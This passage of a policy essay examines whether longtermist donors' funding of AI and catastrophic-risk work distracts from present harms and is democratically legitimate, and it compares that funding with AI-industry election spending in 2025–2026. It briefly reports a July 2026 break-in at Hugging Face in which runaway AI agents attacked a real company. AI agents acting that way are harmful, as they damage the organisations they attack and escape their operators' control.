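- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while arguing for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

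Some critics argue that talk of extinction has effects that distract from present harms. Researchers who assessed this argument asked whether each effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported. One of their better examples is California Governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047.

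Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That doesn't make the analysis wrong. Of the four effects it considers, only the one on politicians concerns what officials attend to, and none concerns staff or think tanks that donors pay for. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, if bias is the problem, a regulator should clean up training data, which might do nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control. They also report that Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, had complained about speculative predictions, so the distraction argument can be useful to a large AI company too.

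They also cite search trends and grants as evidence that interest in AI ethics held up. In Google data from January 2022 onwards, weeks with more searches about existential risk from AI did not generally have fewer searches about current harms or the people who campaign on them. The clearest exception was copyright, for which searches fell by about 0.3 standard deviations for each rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk. The model behind these figures does not account for most other causes, such as news about lawsuits, so they are weak evidence either way.

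Funding for work on other AI risks has grown. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual rate almost quadrupled. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Warnings about catastrophic AI risk may have helped by persuading these donors that the other side of the argument needed money. The groups they fund still have much less money than the AI safety field, so a legislator is still likely to meet fewer of their staff.

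### Whether some catastrophes crowd out others

Longtermist donors give some catastrophic risks more attention than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round gave 93 per cent of its money to AI and biosecurity, and Good Ventures mostly leaves nuclear weapons to other donors. Loi and colleagues point out that a longtermist essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on the challenges advanced AI would bring discusses new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and races for resources in space, but leaves out ecological damage. Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists undervalue slow, indirect dangers. For instance, human rights abuses can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate when a catastrophe threatens. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

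Donors' priorities would push other risks off the agenda only if officials also neglected the catastrophes that donors neglect. The main American law on the subject, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, doesn't fit that pattern. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced it in 2022, and it passed that December as part of the annual defence bill. It uses terms from existential-risk scholarship and defines both global catastrophic and existential risk. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the dangers of the next thirty years.

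The Act covers a broader range of dangers than the donors' grants do. Alongside pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies, Congress included asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and sudden, severe climate change. RAND's 2024 assessment covered all of these, treating AI as the emerging technology. Hardly any longtermist money goes to supervolcanoes, so here the general idea of catastrophic risk helped put a neglected danger on an official list. Hurricanes and floods fall outside the Act, but they already take up most of FEMA's time and money.

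Britain's Biological Security Strategy appeared in June 2023, the same month as the summit announcement. It covers deliberate attacks, which worry longtermists most, as well as laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. The government put the spending behind it at £1.5 billion a year, about 23 times the AI Safety Institute's annual budget. Surveillance of new diseases and faster vaccine development help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, so attention to the risk donors prioritise doesn't have to come at the expense of the other. Ministers had also just been through Covid-19 and had little need for philanthropists to persuade them that pandemics mattered.

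Climate change is even less likely to be pushed off the agenda, because governments and philanthropists spend far more on it than on AI safety. Nuclear risk is the plausible case. The MacArthur Foundation stopped funding that field for its own reasons, and longtermist donors replaced part of the lost money. But those donors may also have drawn people away from nuclear work. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which has steered many effective altruists into policy jobs, said it would focus on helping the arrival of advanced AI go well. A young analyst who might once have studied arms control now has better-paid openings in AI policy. Nobody seems to have counted how many have taken them, and the effect on governments would take years to appear.

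### Growing attention, shared institutions and the incidents of 2026

Defenders have three main replies. One is that total attention can grow, so concern about extinction need not take attention away from other risks. The grants to AI-ethics groups and the bills in Congress support this, at least for the first months after the warnings. The British budgets support it much less, because funding for testing advanced models grew far faster than funding for the regulators.

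They also say that the same institutions can serve both aims. Officials who can inspect a model for help with bioweapons can also inspect it for discrimination, and a duty to report serious incidents would catch either problem. The AI Safety Institute began with work on harms to society, but in February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Whether a shared institution serves both aims therefore depends on what ministers want. The timing suggests that the change owed more to the new Trump administration's hostility to such work than to longtermist donors, many of whom would probably have been content to let the institute do both.

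The third reply is that events have proved the warnings right. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian called the focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction". After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, it was hard to argue that Bletchley should not have had a round table on loss of control. The donors' earlier grants had also helped to build Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the break-in.

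But the warnings could be true and still draw attention away from other risks. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Nature*'s critics, including the paper *Big bang, low bar*, reasonably answer that a large enough disaster deserves some attention even when it is unlikely. The break-in strengthens that case, but it can't show how much attention is right, or whether Britain should have spent £65 million a year on testing models and only £10 million on helping its regulators prepare.

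The break-in was also far less severe than an extinction event. Its victims were companies, which could hire investigators and lawyers. Someone turned down for a job by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved, and so has no incident to report. Officials can therefore easily overlook present harms of this kind, regardless of how many donors focus on other risks.

The incident does weaken the distinction between present and future harms, since runaway agents have now attacked a real company. Laws on incident reporting, outside testing and liability would have helped in July 2026, and would also help people harmed by faulty models in more ordinary ways. Critics such as Raji could support those laws without accepting any claims about extinction. The reply does not address the choice between AI and other catastrophes. If anything, a year of alarming AI incidents gives donors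 and officials another reason to move money and staff towards AI and away from nuclear weapons and pandemics.

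## Whether private donors may legitimately shape public risk policy

Suppose the donors had picked the right risks, and every adviser they paid was honest, independent and open about the money. Some critics would still object, because nobody elected the donors. Their complaint is about democratic legitimacy, the standing that a decision, or an influence on it, gets from citizens' equal say and from accountability to them. The argument has four premises:

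1. Citizens should have roughly equal influence over policy on risks they all share.
2. Large gifts for research, advocacy and government staff give a donor far more influence than other citizens have.
3. Donors answer to no voter, and they often get tax relief for their gifts.
4. Nothing about the gifts outweighs this inequality.

If all four premises are true, the donors' influence is illegitimate however well they behave. Publishing every grant doesn't resolve the objection, because the donor still has more say than her neighbours. Selling the Anthropic shares doesn't either, because her say is just as unequal when she gains nothing from it.

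A hypothetical donor has no investments in medicine or biotechnology and publishes all her grants. She funds every expert in her country who warns the government about engineered pandemics, and nobody else funds any. The government listens and stockpiles masks and vaccines. Five years later an engineered pandemic comes, and the stockpile saves 100,000 people. The donor had enormous influence and was not accountable to voters, yet hardly anyone would wish she had kept her money. Either something outweighs this inequality of influence, or the inequality was bad but gave her no reason to act differently.

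### Giving as a form of power

*Just Giving* (2018), by the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, makes the best-known case that large-scale giving is a form of power. Reich wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that customers can stop buying from a company and voters can remove a politician, but there is "no way to unelect Bill and Melinda Gates". Grantees could complain, but they want the next grant. Americans once worried more about this power. For most of the nineteenth century, creating a grantmaking foundation required a legislature's permission. Louis Brandeis, who later joined the Supreme Court, told a Senate committee that the Rockefeller Foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations".

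Tax relief adds to the complaint, because other taxpayers cover part of the gift. Reich compared two people who each give $1,000 to a food bank and deduct it from their taxable income. At 2017 rates, the gift cost $850 for someone earning $31,000 a year and $610 for someone earning $300,000. The largest donors gain more from another rule, which lets them give away shares without paying tax on the rise in value. A founder who sells $100 million of shares that cost her almost nothing owes up to $23.8 million in federal tax, so she has about $76 million left to give. If she gives the shares instead, the charity gets the whole $100 million.

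Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, also thinks such rules favour the rich. He said so in a July 2026 debate with Reich, published as *What should we do about all this AI money?* in Asterisk, a magazine Coefficient helps to fund. But ending this relief would leave the founder with about three-quarters of the money and nearly all her influence. Reich accepts that even without tax incentives, the very rich would still have far more power through giving. The tax rules are a good reason to reform taxes, but they are a fairly minor part of the case against donors' influence.

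In HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2022), the philosopher Theodore Lechterman wrote that democracy requires people to decide public matters together and on equal terms, while philanthropy lets them decide such matters privately, on the basis of wealth. In his book *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), he reserves essential public goods, the ones that justice requires, for public institutions and lets donors pay for discretionary ones.

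Protection from a pandemic is surely essential, so on Lechterman's view a donor who ran her own national vaccine stockpile would be taking over a decision that belongs to citizens, even if hers was better than the state's. The imagined donor instead paid people to argue, which Lechterman calls expressive giving. Saunders-Hastings writes in *Critical Dialogue*, her 2023 exchange of reviews with him, that he values expressive giving because it contributes to public debate and lets people build support for new ideas of the public good. He objects only that the rich can do so much more of it.

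In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist then at Ohio State University, argues that democracy matters because it lets people deal with one another as equals. In her view, donors can damage this equality by taking control of matters that concern everybody, or by acting paternalistically, helping people without letting them decide what help they want.

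The main example in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, by Saunders-Hastings and Reich, is a Gates Foundation programme against HIV/AIDS in Botswana, which began in 2000. They report that AIDS deaths had fallen significantly by 2005, but that deaths of children and pregnant women had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from ordinary care. They also complained that the foundation had shut Botswana's elected officials out of its decisions. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the officials had a claim to be heard even if the programme did far more good than harm. Excluding the people affected is more disrespectful when a foundation does it than when a company does, because a foundation claims to act for them.

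This argument is hard to apply to donors who say they are protecting humanity. Everyone alive would have some claim to a say, which no foundation could arrange, and the future people whom longtermists most want to protect can't be asked. Saunders-Hastings and Reich ask for less. They would let donors choose whether and where to give, but want them to share control over how the work is done.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes critically about effective altruism, compares today's donors with those of Christian Rome and America's Gilded Age in an essay summarised by Matrice Jacobine (2024) in *Billionaire philanthropy*. He suggests that philanthropists favour the views and methods that made them successful, and find it hard to criticise the institutions that made them rich. In risk policy, such a bias might lead them to prefer technical research to limits on companies.

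The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Thorstad was explaining his opponents' psychology instead of showing that some other policy would do more good. He said a humanities professor's views of billionaires might likewise be explained by his working among people who dislike them. Another reader, Jason, answered that Chappell's standard is fair for philosophers, whose whole argument is on the page. But donors act on private information and unpublished judgements, he said, so outsiders have to look at their conflicts of interest, much as they do with politicians.

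Chappell is right that a suspected bias doesn't show that any particular grant was a mistake. But the legitimacy argument doesn't depend on bias in any direction. One commenter guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had pulled effective altruism to the left, for instance by funding campaigns against mass incarceration. If so, one couple's outlook still shifted a whole movement.

### Whether Reich's defence of foundations covers advocacy

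Reich would keep foundations, for a reason he calls the discovery argument. Politicians need results before the next election and companies before the next earnings report, so neither has much reason to try something that may fail or take thirty years to work. A foundation can try such things because it answers to nobody. It pays for an experiment, publishes the results, and then "auditions" the experiment for adoption by a government that answers to voters.

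Reich takes Andrew Carnegie's public libraries as his model. Carnegie helped to create more than 1,500 of them between 1911 and 1917, usually on condition that the town paid about 10 per cent of the cost each year. His programme ended soon afterwards, and the towns took over the whole cost because citizens wanted to keep their libraries. Reich still regards foundations as undemocratic. "Foundations are plutocratic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, and he asks whether they can serve democratic ends anyway.

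The discovery argument fits longtermist donors in some ways better than it fits most foundations. *Perpetual Giving Machines*, another reply to Reich in Boston Review, points to legislators' extreme bias towards the present, which makes long-term funding more valuable. Its main objection, that the case for long-lived foundations doesn't justify perpetual ones, doesn't apply to Moskovitz and Tuna because they intend to spend their fortune. Tuna told Stanford PACS that they were approaching the rate of giving needed to do so.

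Reich's discovery argument fits less well where one donor supplies most of the money, as in AI safety. He expects discovery to work because many foundations try different things. With one main donor, there are fewer rival experiments to compare.

Advocacy is harder to defend this way than research. If a donor pays to install germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in twenty hospital wards and leaves twenty others alone, everyone can compare infections after a year, and a health ministry can decide whether to adopt the lamps. If she instead pays three people to persuade the ministry to require lamps in every hospital, nobody learns whether the lamps work until the ministry has acted.

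If persuading the ministry counted as the audition, every successful lobbyist would have passed one, and the test would exclude nothing. Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, asked Reich about a similar case, philanthropists who pay for government reform. He answered that the more a donor is tempted to change public policy, the greater the danger of becoming "a plutocratic force". He still thought such work could fit his framework if it sought approval from a legislature or a democratic public, and if the donor was humble.

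A donor's humility is hard to check, so a more useful condition for legitimacy is that officials can compare what the donor offers with alternatives. Legislators who want independent advice on engineered pandemics have almost no alternatives.

Much of the disputed work falls between experiment and lobbying. RAND's project to test AI systems for dangerous abilities produces results that others can repeat. The Horizon fellowship comes close to an experiment in staffing Congress, since its founder hoped the government would eventually make it unnecessary, though Congress hasn't yet taken it over. RAND's draft text for the 2023 executive order is much harder to call an experiment.

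Warnings about rare catastrophes are also hard to confirm, because only the catastrophe can prove them right. The imagined donor's experts could show that engineered pandemics were possible, but not that one would arrive within five years. Reich told Asterisk that philanthropy can rightly look further ahead than markets or elections, but bets about events 300 years away are mostly guesswork.

### *Democratising Risk*

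Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a different problem, which is whose values decide what counts as a catastrophe. When they published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, they worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres that study existential risk. Their target is what they call the techno-utopian approach, and Cremer and Kemp build it out of three beliefs:

- Transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for people to become, or give way to, more capable beings such as enhanced humans or digital minds.
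- Total utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the greatest total well-being, no matter who has it or when they live.
- Strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

Together these make the future enormously important. Jason Matheny, later RAND's president, gave a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to define the field, estimated 10⁵⁸ by counting happy simulated minds across the universe.

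The beliefs also change what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning something like the greatest control over nature that physics allows. On that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would belong in the same category as extinction. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this bizarre. (They add that not every publication in this tradition supports every element, and that they are describing an ideal type.)

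The critics' evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men. Effective altruists are somewhat more mixed. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32.

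Cremer and Kemp themselves say that none of this shows the beliefs are false. They argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one small group's theory steer decisions about everybody's survival. The version of the paper they republished in 2024 criticizes the approach more sharply, for aligning with the interests of elites who are adding to existential risk.

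Cremer and Kemp give an example of values turning into policy. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord rated AI the greatest existential risk of the coming century and recommended research into making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience then gave British policymakers similar advice. Cremer and Kemp noticed that the field was much more willing to support bans in biology. They suggest this is because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian vision of the future, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

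That observation was shrewd in 2021, but it holds less well now, because in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist group, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models.

Cremer and Kemp also worry about the measures governments might take to prevent a catastrophe. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the fear of nuclear war left the president able to order a nuclear attack alone. A threat of extinction could be used to justify even greater powers. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" supposes that a future invention might let almost anyone destroy civilisation. He considers a remedy in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" watch the recordings.

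They propose these changes:

- Researchers should separate the science of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having.
- They should state their moral and factual assumptions openly.
- They should borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which study how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as what might hit them.
- The field should bring in people with different disciplines, backgrounds and beliefs.
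- Deliberative assemblies should consider its policy recommendations, which should then await approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens.

For the last two, Cremer and Kemp rely partly on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individual solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the conclusion of Hong and Page's theorem comes largely from its assumptions. Cremer and Kemp's other reason is more convincing. People who would themselves die in a catastrophe are unlikely to vote for a plan that sacrifices a billion lives for a tiny gain in the chance of a galactic future.

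One answer to the charge that longtermism is a niche creed comes from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the view survives several departures from total utilitarianism. For example, someone who sees no value in adding extra people can still care whether the people who do exist in the future live under a permanent tyranny. This widens the view's appeal among philosophers, though it doesn't show that the public shares it.

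In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley concede that democratic governments can't base policy on strong longtermism, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only what present citizens would pay for their own safety, already justifies spending far more than governments do now. If they are right, a campaign for vaccine stockpiles can be justified without any view about digital minds. Cremer and Kemp's charge would then apply mainly to policies that cost living people more than they would choose to pay.

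Cremer and Kemp's demand for prior approval goes too far if it means experts should keep quiet until an assembly has met. Heart specialists, for example, can recommend a drug without first winning a public vote. The demand makes more sense for policy decisions, especially those that would restrict people's freedom.

### Security in humanity's name

*Existential security* (2023), by Tom Hobson of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds, also raises concerns about emergency powers. It responds to Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations who proposed "existential security" as a policy goal in 2020. Sears thought that national security was too narrow for dangers that threaten everyone, and that treating human survival as a security matter would give it the urgency it needs.

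Sears relied on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow by persuading people that something threatens their survival. Hobson and Corry doubt that this process can safely extend from one country to the whole species. People have at least argued about who belongs to a nation and who speaks for it. "Humanity" sounds as if it includes everyone, but powerful people have often claimed to act in its name while treating others as less than human.

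They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an army on the border, eventually goes away, but there is always another possible future harm, so emergency measures against risks may never end. In the worst case, they think, "a global security elite" would pursue existential security through the existing hierarchy of states.

Hobson and Corry's argument is conceptual, and the most extreme measure they cite, Bostrom's surveillance proposal, has not been adopted by any government. The measures governments have adopted so far look ordinary, such as model testing, reporting rules and disease surveillance. One later event does support their argument. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and stopped focusing on bias, the new name came with a change in whose problems were given priority, though ministers made that choice.

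The international setting makes the legitimacy problem worse. The British Academy's *Philanthropy and global disorder* describes critics' complaint that big philanthropy's influence doesn't come from states or from the system through which states cooperate. A national parliament can judge a donor's ideas, but there is no world parliament to do the same. Reich told Asterisk that his framework doesn't carry over directly to global giving.

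### The funders' reply

Berger rejects Reich's starting point. He came to philanthropy through the philosopher Peter Singer, who asks what each person owes to others, and he sees a billionaire's giving as no different in kind from anyone else's because all donors are trying to realise their own vision of a good world. He found the demand for a public justification "almost imperial". Reich answered with the example of Bill Gates, who watches a documentary about a foreign school curriculum on his exercise bike and then launches a pilot in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about schools while exercising, but not the money to act on them.

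Berger's argument works well for a donor who buys mosquito nets, since her freedom to spend her own money takes nothing from other citizens. It works less well when the gift is meant to bring about a law that everyone must obey, so funders need other arguments for those cases.

Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists, has argued that billionaires' giving is tiny beside public budgets. According to *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, the fifty largest donors gave $16 billion in 2024, while the US government spent almost $7 trillion, more than 400 times as much. These figures show that donors can't replace the state, but they don't measure donors' influence on it, because the federal budget pays mostly for pensions, health care and defence. A donor's spending should be compared with the total spent on advising governments about the same risk, and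 the imagined donor supplied all of that.

Another reply is that elected officials still decide, which is true and important. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the government in the imagined case could have ignored every warning. But officials can only choose among the dangers that someone has described to them. If the one donor in that case had cared about solar storms instead, the same ministers would probably have stockpiled electrical transformers, and 100,000 people would have died.

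Berger's most distinctive argument is that philanthropy suits causes he described to Smith as "non-majoritarian". For example, he told Asterisk that people who need a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections and are too poor to attract drug companies. He also said that new housing in a city mainly benefits people who don't live there yet, so they can't vote for its council. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of the campaign to build more housing.

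Housing is a better comparison for catastrophic risk than malaria, because housing campaigners also ask elected officials to change rules that bind everybody. But would-be residents are real people who can tell a reporter or pollster what they want and object if the campaign misrepresents them. The imagined pandemic is a poor example of a non-majoritarian cause, because most of the people it would have killed were voters. They had neglected their own safety, which is a reason to warn them, but the majority was hardly ignoring somebody else.

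People who don't yet exist are the clearest example of a group with no vote, but their numbers make it difficult for anyone to speak for them. If 10¹⁶ people may live in future, as Matheny estimated, they outnumber the eight billion now alive by more than a million to one, and anyone who cast all their votes would win every election. Equal say for future people therefore can't mean equal votes by proxy, and an unelected donor is an odd choice of proxy in any case. Wales has tried a more modest approach with a 2015 law that created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom ministers appoint and who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them.

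The funders' best reply is that a more equal process would make very large mistakes. Many theorists who value democratic procedure for its own sake allow exceptions when it would lead to grave wrongs. Thomas Christiano, for instance, holds that a majority may not take away basic liberties or a minimum standard of living. *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* likewise separates the value of democracy as a procedure from the value of its results. A death toll of 100,000 would surely count as a grave wrong, so the exception seems to cover the imagined donor.

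An exception that lets donors steer policy when the stakes are high gives weaker support than it seems to for a donor whose warnings about a deadly disease came true, because nobody could know beforehand that she was right. If ten equally sincere donors each paid for warnings about a different disaster and only one disaster came, the exception would have allowed all ten to steer policy. It also applies only if no fairer method would have prevented the deaths, and a public health agency with its own budget for unlikely diseases might have done so.

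The donor had no good reason to keep her money, since keeping it would not have made citizens more equal in any way worth having, and many of them would have died. The complaint about inequality is better directed at the state, which had left one private person as its only source of warnings, and at a system in which people worried about other dangers couldn't afford to be heard. On this reading, the remedy is to add advisers and funders rather than stop the existing ones.

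### What the public thinks

The charge that donors impose their own agenda would be much weaker if the public wanted the same things. On AI, public and donor views are closer than Cremer and Kemp would have predicted. A Politico poll cited by Forlini in September 2026 found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donors hardly need Berger's non-majoritarian defence for a worry that most Americans share.

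People who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about the response. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, 72 per cent of Americans wanted to slow AI development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Coefficient's AI money goes largely to safety research, testing and training, which are compatible with development at full speed. If that poll is a fair guide, the public is more cautious than the main donor. The survey experiments in Zurich also found that people think AI's immediate harms are more likely than extinction, yet those harms get much less of the donors' money.

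Donors and the public rank the other risks differently. In an April 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about 63 per cent of Americans said preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction should be a top foreign policy priority, and about 52 per cent said the same of reducing the spread of infectious diseases. Coefficient's AI fund gave about five times as much in 2025 as went to biosecurity, and Good Ventures mostly leaves nuclear weapons to others. A donor can defend this by saying that she looks for neglected problems, and that governments already spend heavily on the popular ones. But it does mean that donors aren't simply funding the public's priorities.

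Longtermists and the public differ most deeply over why extinction would be bad. Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked people in Britain to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. A longtermist thinks the step from 80 to 100 per cent is much worse than the step from 0 to 80, because it removes the whole future. Only about 23 per cent of participants agreed, but about 77 per cent did in a group told to assume that humanity would have a very good future if it survived. So ordinary people don't start with the longtermist ranking, but many accept it when they assume such a future.

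Even complete public agreement with donors wouldn't settle whether their influence is legitimate. A king's decrees may match public opinion, but his subjects still have no recourse when they disagree with him. Donors also help shape public opinion. Two donor-funded groups organised the public warnings about AI in spring 2023, and journalists and advocates with the same backing have been explaining the danger ever since. AI companies have done so too, and the break-in at Hugging Face probably persuaded more people than any campaign. Public agreement does matter for the narrower charge that donors are forcing a fringe belief on an unwilling public, and for AI that charge now looks wrong.

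### Remedies

Pooled funds are the easiest reform, and Coefficient already runs several. They reduce a grantee's dependence on one donor, and Reich recommends them to new donors who want to give quickly without hiring a large staff. But they spread influence only among rich people. A pool would be more legitimate if people who aren't donors helped choose its grants. Lechterman similarly suggested, in his reply to Saunders-Hastings, that where governments fail to regulate powerful donors, the donors should give the people they affect some input and oversight.

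Lotteries would limit donors' discretion more directly. The funder's staff reject weak proposals, then choose among the rest at random. Several public research funders, including the British Academy, have tried this. It would help a scholar who fears losing a grant for criticising Open Philanthropy, because nobody could mark her proposal down once it had passed the initial screening, although staff would still set the standard for passing.

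How much value a grant lottery would lose depends on how well grantmakers can judge proposals. Berger told Asterisk that in the kind of giving Coefficient does, perhaps 1 per cent of grants produce nearly all the value. Suppose 200 proposals are good enough to fund, there is money for 100, and two of them will turn out to matter. A lottery would miss both about a quarter of the time, which would be a terrible loss if staff could have spotted them but no loss if they couldn't. A funder could test its staff's judgment by awarding a tenth of its budget by lottery for several years and comparing the results with those of the grants staff chose.

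Lechterman's own proposal is the most radical. Every citizen would get equal vouchers for the nonprofits of her choice, and groups that use gifts to spread ideas could accept only vouchers. The rich could buy more, at a price that rises with each purchase. In a hypothetical version where the first extra $100 voucher costs $100, the second $200, the third $300, and so on, giving $100,000 would cost about $50 million, and nobody could afford to match the $97 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET. Citizens would have far more equal influence over public debate, but they might have spent no vouchers on engineered pandemics before one happened, leaving the imagined country without warning. American courts would almost certainly strike down such a scheme as a limit on free speech.

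Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lot get time and expert advice to consider an issue. France's climate convention, which began in 2019, brought together 150 people who agreed on 149 proposals, including a new crime of ecocide. President Macron promised to pass on nearly all of them unchanged, but his government and parliament then weakened many. An assembly on catastrophic risk could say which dangers people would pay to reduce and which freedoms they would give up, questions that donors have no special right to answer. It couldn't discover a danger that nobody had told it about. If the experts who briefed it all came from groups with the same funder, that donor would still influence the assembly, so the organisers would have to look for witnesses outside the field.

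Public funding is the best way to give legislators advice that no donor has paid for. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for committees of both parties. It cost a little over $20 million a year when Congress closed it, perhaps $45 million in today's money, which is less than Coefficient spent on biosecurity in 2025. The Government Accountability Office has done some similar work since, but Congress could revive the old office and give it a duty to look for unlikely disasters.

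Politicians can also silence such an office, as the closure showed, and they are most tempted to do so when its findings are unwelcome. Private donors are useful then, because no minister can cut their budget. The best arrangement for the imagined country would have been a public agency that listed engineered pandemics among the country's dangers, and a donor who could keep funding warnings if the government closed the agency.

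## Industry money and the political use of the criticism

Congress has not revived its technology office, so its members still get much of their advice on AI from private parties, who also supply some of their campaign money. How bad longtermist money looks therefore depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a legislator weighing a licensing bill hears from thirty company lobbyists and three analysts paid by a longtermist donor. Someone asking how a democracy should organise its advice would compare this with a system in which nobody pays for access, and would object to all thirty-three. But to decide whether the donor should stop, one would compare it with the legislator hearing only from the thirty lobbyists.

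Critics tend to make the first comparison and donors the second. Either is reasonable, but it is unfair to hold the donor to the ideal and the companies to ordinary practice. The second comparison is also a limited defence, because the analysts balance the lobbyists only where the two disagree. A bill on biased hiring software, for example, may have no paid supporters. The defence also depends on the donors' money being separate from the industry's, which was only partly true in the 2026 elections.

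### Election spending in 2025 and 2026

Technology companies have lobbied steadily for many years. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024, and OpenAI reported spending under $2 million. Large election spending over AI and other catastrophic risks is newer. It began on the longtermist side in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC backed Carrick Flynn in Oregon. Some of FTX's political giving that year was illegal, and Ryan Salame, a senior colleague of Bankman-Fried, pleaded guilty in 2023 to making unlawful political contributions.

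The AI industry's main effort, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and copied a network of super PACs that cryptocurrency companies had built. Public First started some months later to oppose it. Both have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. The table compares them with two other large efforts. The figures for the two networks come from federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The figures for the other two are announced sums, from Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026).

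| Group | Who pays | Sum | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50m; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25m | $80.8m raised, $37.6m spent | Light rules, set federally, that override state laws |
| Public First | A nonprofit with mostly anonymous donors; Anthropic staff, $3.2m | $23.3m spent | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $110m committed | Fewer state rules on AI |
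| Innovation Council | Anonymous donors | $100m planned | President Trump's AI agenda |

Announced sums deserve some caution. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April 2026 they had raised more than $140 million. That is about $60 million more than the filings record, and some of the difference may be pledges or money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't report its donors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brockman also withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

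The industry's network is about as concentrated as the philanthropy its supporters criticise. Three households supplied about 93 per cent of what Leading the Future raised. That gives a Herfindahl index of about 2,900, or about 4,800 if Andreessen and Horowitz, who run one investment firm, count as a single source. The index for AI safety philanthropy was about 5,400 in 2025, with about 3,300 expected for 2026.

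Total spending is a poor guide to whether longtermists or the industry have more influence. Coefficient's AI fund gave away $324 million in 2025, almost nine times what Leading the Future spent in the whole election cycle, but most of the fund's money pays for research and training, and American law bars foundations from paying for campaign advertisements. The fair comparison is between Coefficient's spending on policy advice and the companies' spending on lobbyists, policy staff and friendly think tanks, but nobody seems to have worked out either figure.

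### What the money bought

The largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry defeated the candidate it had singled out, but the winner held similar views. The safety side had spent nearly twice as much as the industry, and its loss was similar to that of Flynn's backers.

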